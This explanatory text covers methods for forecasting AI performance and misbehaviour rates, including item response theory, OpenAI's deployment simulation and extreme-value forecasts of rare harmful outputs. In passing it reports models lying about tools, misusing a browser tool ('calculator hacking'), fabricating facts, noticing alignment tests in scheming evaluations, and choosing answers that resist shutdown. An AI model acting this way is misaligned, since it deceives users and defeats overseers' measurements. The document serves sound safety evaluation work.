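A developer can recalibrate only on questions the system has already answered. Evaluators often need a prediction earlier, for a draft benchmark that no system has attempted or for a system released last week. An assessor makes such a prediction by combining information about the system and the task.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

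Many assessors build on *item response theory* (IRT), which psychometricians developed to analyse human exams. It gives each system $m$ an ability $\theta_m$, and each item $x$ (a single question or task) a difficulty $\delta_x$ and a discrimination $\alpha_x$. The probability of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_x(\theta_m-\delta_x)}}$$

A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and the discrimination sets how steeply success rises with ability. Taking log odds gives

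$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_x\theta_m-\alpha_x\delta_x$$

which is a straight line in ability for each item. If every discrimination is 1, the whole model is a logistic regression with one indicator feature per system and one per item. METR's time-horizon curve has a similar form, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.

In an IRT model, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so an ability of 2 has meaning only relative to the other systems and items in the fit. Zhou and colleagues object that IRT parameters depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks the analyst used. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to logistic regression on similar grounds, because its coefficients change with the mix of tasks, whereas a capability should be a fixed property of the system.

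How much this matters depends on how misspecified the model is. If the log odds are linear, a different mix of tasks changes only the noise in the estimated coefficients. If they aren't, each mix gives different coefficients, as with the line fitted to a curve. Suppose the questions have four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time, and the system's true success rate is 0.25 plus 0.75 times a logistic curve with discrimination 1. On items two units below the system's ability, the log odds rise by 0.97 per unit of ability, but on items two units above it they rise by only 0.35. An evaluator who tested only the easier items would predict about 1% success on an item five units above the system's ability, where the true rate is just over 25%.

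A single ability also forces every item with positive discrimination to rank the systems in the same order. A mathematics specialist that beats a generalist at algebra and loses at law doesn't fit. Multidimensional IRT gives each system several abilities $\Theta_{mk}$ and each item a loading $K_{xk}$ on each of them:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_x\Big(\sum_k K_{xk}\Theta_{mk}-\delta_x\Big)$$

Adding up the differences between abilities and demands lets a strong ability compensate for a weak one, which isn't always realistic. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is too low. But the four differences add up to +4, and a logistic curve converts that sum to a 98% probability of success. The *measurement layouts* of Tešić and colleagues instead calculate a separate probability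 for each demand and multiply them together. If the same logistic curve is applied to each difference, the product is 7%.

### Far below an item's difficulty

Suppose a system's ability is five units below an item's difficulty. The predicted success rate is 7 in 1,000 attempts if the item's discrimination is 1.0, and 29 in 1,000 if it is 0.7.

Data from near the middle of the curves may not show which discrimination is right. The curves with discriminations of 1.0 and 0.7 predict 62% and 59% half a unit above the difficulty, and 38% and 41% half a unit below it. If all the tested systems were at these two points and their abilities were known exactly, it would take about 750 responses for the difference in discrimination to equal two standard errors. With one response from each of 55 systems, the standard error of the discrimination would be 0.56.

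Adaptive testing picks the items that carry the most Fisher information about a system's ability, $\alpha_x^2\,p(1-p)$. For a given discrimination $\alpha_x$, this is largest where the system's probability of success $p$ is one half. Adaptive testing can therefore measure ability with few items, but it collects few responses where success is very likely or very unlikely. It doesn't help with predictions there, which depend on the assumed logistic shape.

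### Four ways to hold data out

The results can be arranged in a grid with a row for each system and a column for each task. An analyst can test an assessor under different kinds of shift by hiding different parts of this grid.

| Held out | What the assessor has to do | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|
| Individual responses | Fill gaps for systems and tasks it has data on | None |
| Random tasks | Predict difficulty from the task's features | None in the mix of tasks |
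| Systems | Predict from the system's features or a few of its answers | None if chosen at random; often extrapolation if they are newer and stronger |
| Whole benchmarks | Predict for tasks of a different kind | Covariate shift, often with conditional shift and extrapolation |

Holding out a benchmark can involve conditional shift because two tasks with identical features may still differ in difficulty, for example if one benchmark grades more strictly. Accurate predictions of hidden responses are therefore weak evidence that predictions will be accurate on a new benchmark. Predicting results for randomly held-out systems is also easier than predicting them for the latest systems, which Pimpale and colleagues held out when they tested capability forecasts.

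### New systems on established tasks

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested how well a new model's answers to a few items predict its accuracy on other tasks. Their dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They repeatedly split the models at random, using 55 to fit the assessor and 10 to test it. The assessor received some of each test model's answers and predicted that model's average accuracy on 112 other tasks.

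Their assessor models a general ability that affects performance on every item, plus a few specific abilities. The general ability matters most, since a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance in the results. The assessor picks each new item to make its predictions on the target tasks as precise as possible. Its mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128. Weighing each item's information against its length cut the text needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Always picking the shortest items did much worse.

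The best baseline depended on the amount of data. When each method picked all its items in advance, IRT with a single ability did about as well as the multidimensional version up to 32 items, but ridge regression overtook both at 1,024. Ridge regression also did best when the items were chosen at random from a single task. This is the usual tradeoff between bias and variance, although ridge regression had the advantage of being fitted separately for each target task.

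Krumdick and colleagues use "interpolation" for prediction on unseen items from the tasks the model has sampled, and "extrapolation" for prediction on other tasks. The table gives interpolation errors, in percentage points, when all the items come from one task.

| Assessor | 2 items | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average so far, shrunk towards other models' average | 15.17 | 8.52 | 4.11 |
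| Ridge regression | 10.20 | 6.33 | 3.74 |
| IRT, equal discriminations | 11.76 | 6.91 | 3.52 |
| IRT, separate discriminations | 8.93 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| Multidimensional IRT | 8.53 | 5.46 | 3.38 |

With 128 items, all the methods come close to the limit of the measurement. Each prediction was scored against 128 held-out answers, which measure a 70% success rate with a standard error of 4 points. Even a prediction equal to the model's true success rate would differ from the measured rate by 3.2 points on average.

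The 112 tasks were new only to the test models. The 55 fitting models had answered every item, so the assessor already had an estimate of each item's difficulty. The experiment supports predictions for a new system on established tasks, but not for tasks that no model has attempted. The test on new systems was also fairly easy, because 17 of the 65 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and a random split usually leaves models closely related to the test models in the fitting data. The main results exclude reasoning models, though a preliminary check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no clear loss of accuracy.

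If all 55 fitting models fail an item, the data put no upper limit on its difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues drop such items from the fit and predict that every new model will fail them. This works well for models of ordinary strength, but a model much stronger than its predecessors will solve some of these items, to which the assessor assigns zero probability of success. The main results also don't show whether the probabilities for individual items are calibrated, because they concern task averages, where overestimates on hard items could cancel underestimates on easy ones.

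### New tasks and new benchmarks for coding agents

If no system has attempted a task, the assessor has to infer its difficulty from its features. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) did this for four coding benchmarks. They first used IRT to estimate the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties, then predicted the difficulties from the tasks' features with ridge regression. Some features were a language model's ratings of the task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. Others came from an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the task and its reference solution.

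Each agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The researchers treated an agent's ability as the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability. The table gives the AUC for each way of holding out data, with a simple baseline's AUC in brackets. The baseline uses average success rates, such as the agent's average on other tasks.

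| Held out | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.939 | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.925 |
| Agents | 0.930 (0.852) | – | – | 0.923 (0.839) |
| Tasks | 0.841 (0.718) | 0.763 (0.656) | 0.787 (0.718) | 0.792 (0.732) |
| Whole benchmark | – | 0.696 (0.571) | 0.743 (0.637) | – |

The method was tested only on new agents whose language model and scaffold had each appeared in the fitting data, so it can't predict the results of a newly released model. For a new combination, the predicted ability was about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks, which is useful when a full run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350–500. The scaffold ability estimates are less reliable, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data.

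For new tasks, much of the improvement came from information beyond the problem statement. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the statement alone gave an AUC of 0.786. Adding information about the code repository, the tests and the reference solution raised it to 0.845. Benchmark designers have all of this information, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a real, unsolved problem has no reference solution, so the AUC they could expect is probably closer to 0.786.

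Adding the embedding to the ratings raised the AUC for new tasks on three of the four benchmarks, but for new benchmarks it lowered the AUC from 0.696 to 0.674 on SWE-bench Pro and from 0.743 to 0.719 on GSO. The embedding probably captures patterns specific to the benchmarks in the fitting data. An evaluator who chose features by their performance on random held-out tasks would therefore have chosen the wrong ones for a new benchmark.

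Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues evaluate these predictions by AUC, which doesn't measure calibration. If the assessor underestimated the difficulty of every GSO task by two units, a true 10% chance of success would become a prediction of 45%, but the AUC would stay the same because all the log odds would shift by the same amount. Such an error is quite plausible, because ridge regression pulls predicted difficulties towards the average of the tasks used for fitting, and GSO tasks are harder on average than those in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In a fit to all four benchmarks, the average difficulty was 2.91 for GSO, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified. The predicted probabilities may still be useful for finding the harder tasks in a draft benchmark, but an evaluator shouldn't use them to forecast a pass rate without some results from the new benchmark.

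### General demand scales

Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) describe a task using 18 scales that don't depend on how other systems performed on it. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover knowledge, and two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. Each level, from 0 to "5+", has a written description and three examples. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

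The volume scale accounts for tasks that are harder because they have more steps, even if no single step is harder. If a system gets 95% of simple additions right and its errors are independent, it will get all of a set of ten right only about 60% of the time. An assessor without this feature would underestimate the system's ability at arithmetic.

For OpenAI's o1, withholding whole benchmarks barely raised the assessor's calibration error, to 0.015, although its AUC fell sharply. Zhou and colleagues also report that assessors using the demand ratings predicted success better than those based on embeddings or fine-tuning, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. The ratings may transfer better because they mean roughly the same thing on every benchmark, whereas a model fine-tuned on text can learn benchmark-specific cues such as question format.

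These results are encouraging, but errors on different benchmarks can cancel out when calibration error is computed over all the benchmarks together, as they did for the two groups of conversations that shared a score of 0.3. Someone applying an assessor to a single new benchmark needs to see the calibration error for each withheld benchmark separately.

The scale's upper limit is also a problem for frontier systems. All demands of level 5 or above get the same rating, so an assessor treats a task just over that level like one far beyond it. As benchmarks get harder, the success rate among tasks rated "5+" will fall while their ratings stay the same. Relative to the ratings, this is conditional shift, even though the tasks themselves have become more demanding.

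Ratings also depend on the model that produces them. *Scales++* (2025), which uses demand scales to pick small subsets of benchmarks, takes its ratings from GPT-4o. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested three raters for their own criteria. They refitted the assessor for each rater, but its AUC on GSO still fell from 0.804 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.746 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.701 with GPT-5.4. On the other three benchmarks, the choice of rater made little difference. Changing the rater without refitting risks a larger error, because a rating of 3 may no longer mean the same thing.

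### Logistic regression or trees

An evaluator can fit an assessor on task features using logistic regression or *boosted trees*, which sum many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Trees can represent a rule such as "the system fails if any one demand exceeds its ability". Ordinary logistic regression adds up the effects of the demands, so a low demand on one scale can offset an excessive demand on another.

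Tešić and colleagues object that flexible assessors can learn implausible relations, such as success at low and high demands but failure in between. Noise alone can make harder tasks look easier. Suppose a system solves 60% of tasks at level 3 and 50% at level 4. If the data contain 20 tasks from each level, the harder tasks will show the higher success rate in about one sample in five. A tree can fit this reversal, but a logistic regression with one coefficient per demand can't.

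A reversal can also be real in the source data, for instance if the longest questions in one benchmark contain hints. A model that learns this reversal predicts better on that benchmark and worse on others. Libraries such as XGBoost let the evaluator require that predicted success never rises with a given demand, which prevents such reversals while still letting the model combine demands flexibly.

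This constraint doesn't change how trees extrapolate. Suppose a system's success rate is 50% at level 3, its log odds fall by 1 per level, and the fitting data contain no tasks above level 3. At level 5, logistic regression predicts 12%, while the tree still predicts about 50%. The logistic prediction is better if the trend continues, but logistic regression has the same weakness in the tail as IRT.

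Tešić and colleagues compared linear regression, two flexible methods (XGBoost and TabPFN) and their own measurement layouts on a contest for cooperative AI agents. For most entries, all four predicted better than using the average score, but for several entries none predicted well. This comparison can't settle the objection. Each demand was either present or absent, so no single demand could show a reversal between low, middle and high levels. The researchers also split the data by row, and each of the 51 scenarios had up to 16 rows, so most test rows came from scenarios that were also in the fitting data. A proper test would need graded demands and held-out scenarios.

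## Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in use

A developer about to release a new model wants to know how often it will misbehave across millions of conversations. Most safety tests can't measure this directly, because their designers choose prompts likely to provoke failures. If a model gives harmful answers to 6% of such prompts, its rate in ordinary use could be one in a thousand or one in a million, depending on how often users send similar prompts.

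### Replaying old conversations

*Deployment simulation*, the method behind Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4, tests the new model on a random sample of real conversations instead. It has five steps:

1. The developer draws random user messages from recent traffic with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and discards the rest.
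2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader labels every reply. In this study it was GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions for each category of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the two rates.

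Let $f(h)$ be the probability that the new model misbehaves in its reply to prefix $h$. The simulation estimates the average of $f(h)$ over the old model's traffic. It fits no curve, so it has no error from a misestimated slope, and its variance comes only from counting. A behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies should appear about ten times in 200,000 simulated replies, and the standard error of that count is about a third of its value.

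Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the company's traffic. The rates also count what the grader flags, so if the grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, a forecast can look accurate when the predicted and measured rates are both wrong.

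### Two cheaper forecasts

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. This forecast uses no measurements of the new model. Its variance is low if the developer has labelled plenty of the last model's production traffic, and its bias comes from any change in the misbehaviour rate between the two releases.

The other alternative uses *Challenging Prompts*, a set of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on them in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. For each category, let $x$ be the share of unsafe answers on these prompts and $q$ the production rate. Williams and colleagues fitted

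$$\ln q=\alpha\ln x+\beta$$

to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then inserted GPT-5.4's share. Each line has two parameters and three data points. The table shows the data for two categories, with production rates per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, unsafe share | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hate, production rate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
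| Self-harm, unsafe share | 5.1% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Self-harm, production rate | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The calculations below use these rounded rates and omit the paper's smoothing, which adds half a case to every count, so they differ slightly from the published forecasts.

For hate, the three values of $\ln x$ have a mean of 1.99 and a sum of squared deviations of 2.38. GPT-5.4's value is 1.74, close to the middle. Its leverage, the factor by which noise in the fitted rates carries over to the forecast, is therefore

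$$\frac13+\frac{(1.74-1.99)^2}{2.38}\approx0.36$$

The fitted slope is 0.16 and the forecast is 19 per 100,000, about half the observed 39.0. The forecast is poor because the past points don't lie near a line. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had fairly similar unsafe shares, but their production rates differed more than threefold, and the line misses those rates by factors of 1.9 and 1.7. With only one spare data point to estimate this scatter, the standard 95% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 200,000 in each direction. Leverage isn't the problem, since independent 10% errors in the three past rates would typically move the forecast by only 6%.

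For self-harm, GPT-5.4's unsafe share is far below the range of the earlier models. Those models' three values of $\ln x$ are close together, with squared deviations that sum to 0.103, and GPT-5.4's value is 1.45 below their mean, so its leverage is about 21. The forecast of 4.4 is close to the observed 3.7 only by luck. If GPT-5.2's production rate had been 4.0 or 6.0 instead of 5.0, the forecast would have been 2.4 or 7.2.

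The same extrapolation failed badly for non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with crimes that don't involve physical violence. The unsafe share was between 7.7% and 16.3% for the earlier models and 0.0% for GPT-5.4. Zero has no logarithm, so the forecast depended on the small positive number that the smoothing put in its place. Working back from the published forecast, that number was about 0.16%, which implies a leverage of about 65. For extremism, the unsafe share was 0.0% for all three earlier models, so the data contained practically no information about the slope. The published forecasts for the four categories were:

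| Category | Log-log line | Last release's rate | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 18.6 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

### How well the simulation did

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5 and that its largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

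Williams and colleagues also checked whether each method predicted the direction in which a rate would change. In the categories that Challenging Prompts cover, 13 production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because its unsafe share for extremism was 0.0% before and after. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

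Across 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The average error on the log scale was also nearly the same, a factor of about 1.75 for the simulation and 1.8 for GPT-5.2's rates.

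The researchers preregistered two tests comparing the simulation with each rival method by average log loss across categories. Each test's *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. The forecasts and data changed twice, and so did the results. The table also gives the number of categories in which the simulation had the lower loss.

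| Version | Against last release's rate | Against the log-log line |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| Updated forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic simulation. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but Williams and colleagues didn't look at the outcomes until the day after they made the forecasts. They then found two errors in the inputs. One was in the code for the log-log line, and fixing it made the line more accurate. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the last release's rate look like a less accurate forecast than it was. Both errors had made the simulation look better by comparison. Because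 the corrections came after the outcomes were known, the researchers say the final result against the log-log line isn't confirmatory, even though *p* is below 0.05. The only forecasts made before release, those of 6 March, didn't significantly beat either rival.

A few common behaviours largely determine the average log loss. The simulation forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000, and the observed rate was 322. By the log-loss formula, this 2.5-fold underestimate added about 40% more to the log loss than the 21-fold underestimate of the much rarer calculator hacking. The simulation's biggest success was on lying about tools, where it forecast 198 cases and the observed rate was 207, while GPT-5.2's rate was 65. This gain nearly offsets how much worse the simulation did than the last release's rate on fabricated facts. Williams and colleagues say that they care more about large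 multiplicative errors, but that these are harder to test statistically.

The paper emphasizes that the simulation was more accurate than the last release's rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It was less accurate in 6 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because the last release's rate is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and nearly right in the second. Before release, a developer doesn't know which group a category will fall into. Still, the 8 categories where the simulation did better suggest that it detects real changes, which the last release's rate can't do.

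Part of the simulation's error looks like a stable bias. For harassment, the simulated rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5, while the production rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4, which are 1.7 to 1.9 times higher. A developer could remove this bias by also running the old model through the simulation, then multiplying the old model's production rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment, this gives forecasts of 44.9, 60.1 and 54.4, all closer to the production rates. But across all 27 published comparisons with Challenging Prompts, the average error is about the same with or without the adjustment. The adjusted forecast uses three noisy rates instead of one, and for the rarest behaviours the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias.

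### Changed conversations and an unfaithful environment

GPT-5.4's simulated replies to old and new conversations split the forecast error into two parts. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ its simulated rate on its own later conversations, and $r_{\text{prod}}$ its production rate. Then

$$\ln\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{prod}}}=\ln\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}+\ln\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{prod}}}$$

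The first term on the right is the *prefix error*, caused by covariate shift, and the second is the *environment error*, caused by conditional shift.

Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. This fits the behaviour, which is misuse of a browser tool. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the production version, and say they have since fixed this.

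Such errors may be easier to reduce than those caused by changes in what users ask, but tools that act on the outside world remain a problem. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and network services. Recreating all of these is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, with GPT-5.4 as the simulator. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only connections to network services. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator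 had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. This shows that typical sessions look realistic to one judge, but a flaw that appears in one session in a thousand would hardly affect that figure and could still badly distort the measured rate of a rare behaviour. A more directly relevant result is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions in this setting.

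The environment also differs from real use if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional evaluations. In one set of evaluations for scheming (covert pursuit of goals that the developer doesn't want), the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real traffic and 0.007% in simulated traffic. Replaying real conversations thus removes most of this source of conditional shift, at least for GPT-5.2.

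Prefix error was smaller across these releases, but they were all fairly similar chat products. If a new model comes with a new tool, old conversations contain no requests that use it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of robustness to such sudden changes.

It is unclear how recent the prefixes should be. The GPT-5.2 sample ran from 11 December to 31 January, so even its newest conversations were 40 days old when the measurement of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March. The researchers chose a long window to cover seasonal variation but later suspected that recent data would have been better, because rates varied within each model's deployment. System-prompt updates may partly explain this variation. In the categories with the largest changes, rates varied even more between successive models. Rare behaviours need a longer window than common ones, because there are fewer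 cases to count.

### Old public chats as a substitute

Outside auditors can't sample OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users let their conversations be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

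Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production conversations. For most categories, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of three of the production rate. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are weak evidence for choosing between two models, but an auditor could still use them to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 500 replies from one that occurs once in 20,000.

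Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and the graders had relied on it to identify misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. All of these models came from OpenAI, as did the chatbot in the WildChat conversations, so WildChat may be less useful for predicting how other companies' models behave. It also contains little that resembles the work of modern coding agents.

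### Behaviours too rare to count

No choice of prefixes helps if a behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The limit is higher for behaviours that nobody has catalogued, because the audit has to discover them first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new type that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour must occur at least about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations, or 20 expected cases in 700,000, to have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, so they could rule out only types more common than that, and only if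 the audit is as sensitive as they assumed. The evidence for its sensitivity is a single retrospective case, in which the audit would have found calculator hacking in simulated replies by GPT-5.1 before that model's release.

Williams and colleagues propose extending the range in future versions by oversampling dangerous prefixes and correcting with importance weights. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small sample. A language model's replies are random, so even a query that it nearly always refuses has some small probability $p$ of producing the harmful behaviour, called the query's *elicitation probability*. This probability is more informative than a single safe reply, because even when a test set produces no failures, some of its queries may be much more likely to produce the behaviour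 than others.

They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, says that the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distributions if it settles down to a stable shape at all. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of $S$ becomes a straight line at high scores:

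$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad a<0$$

The score that only one query in $n$ exceeds has $S=1/n$. Substituting this and solving gives

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad -\ln p_n=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

so $-\ln p_n$ falls as a power of $n$. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 typically has a one-in-100-million chance of producing harmful instructions, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent of ten has halved from 8 to 4, and it halves again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is 1% for the most dangerous query in 10,000, 10% for the most dangerous in 100,000, and 32% for the most dangerous in a million.

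Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest scores. If those scores had independent errors, the leverage of a forecast would be about 3 for ten times the number of queries in the test set, 8 for a hundred times and 15 for a thousand times. Ranked scores aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how quickly the forecast comes to depend on a few queries.

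The fitted tail also gives the probability of at least one harmful reply when each of $n$ queries receives one reply. This is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that query $i$ gets a harmful reply. It can be large even if every $p_i$ is small. For 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, it is 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely several Claude models were to answer with a particular harmful sentence or keyword, and used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for large sets. They compared their method with a bell curve fitted to all the scores in the sample. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

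| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The bell curve uses all the data, so it has lower variance, but its shape depends largely on ordinary queries and it can be badly wrong in the tail. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries barely improved its forecasts for the most dangerous query, whereas the line's average error fell by 0.7 powers of ten, as one would expect if the bell curve's error comes mainly from bias and the line's from variance. The bell curve also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

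Even the better method is off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, although many of the true probabilities were so small that a fiftyfold error would hardly matter. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, says that 86% of forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues give a general figure of 72% for the most dangerous query.

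Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence because it takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Forecasts for the most dangerous query were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that nothing in deployment would be worse than the worst test query. When the highest probability was below 50% in testing but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the change three times out of four.

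They also applied it to multiple-choice questions in which some answers were misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. They varied the system prompt and tried to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer under any prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When they averaged the probabilities over ten questions instead of using one, the two methods did about equally well.

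### When the queries themselves change

All of these tests drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues assume the distribution of queries stays fixed, and say they studied only changes in the number of queries. In practice, attackers adapt their queries to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

A shift's effect on the forecast depends on the kind of shift. If dangerous queries of every familiar type become $c$ times as common, the share of queries scoring above any high score $\psi$ becomes $c\,S(\psi)$. The most dangerous of $n$ queries is then as dangerous as the most dangerous of $cn$ queries was before the shift. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 10% to 32%. A developer who can estimate $c$ can therefore handle this shift by extrapolating along the same line to $cn$ queries.

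Forecasts based on old queries can miss a new type of attack. Suppose one query in 1,000 uses a newly discovered trick that works half the time. Among 100,000 queries, about 100 will use it, so a harmful reply is practically certain. The old queries contain no sign of the trick, and their highest scores can still lie on a perfectly straight line. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would help once the new queries start to arrive.

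Later methods measure rare probabilities more efficiently but don't remove this limitation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the elicitation probability of a single query. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the altered one. This is importance weighting applied to outputs instead of inputs. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of producing a harmful reply in 500. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates of this kind as inputs to Jones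 and colleagues' forecasts. That would reduce the noise in the ten highest scores, but not the error from sampling the wrong queries.

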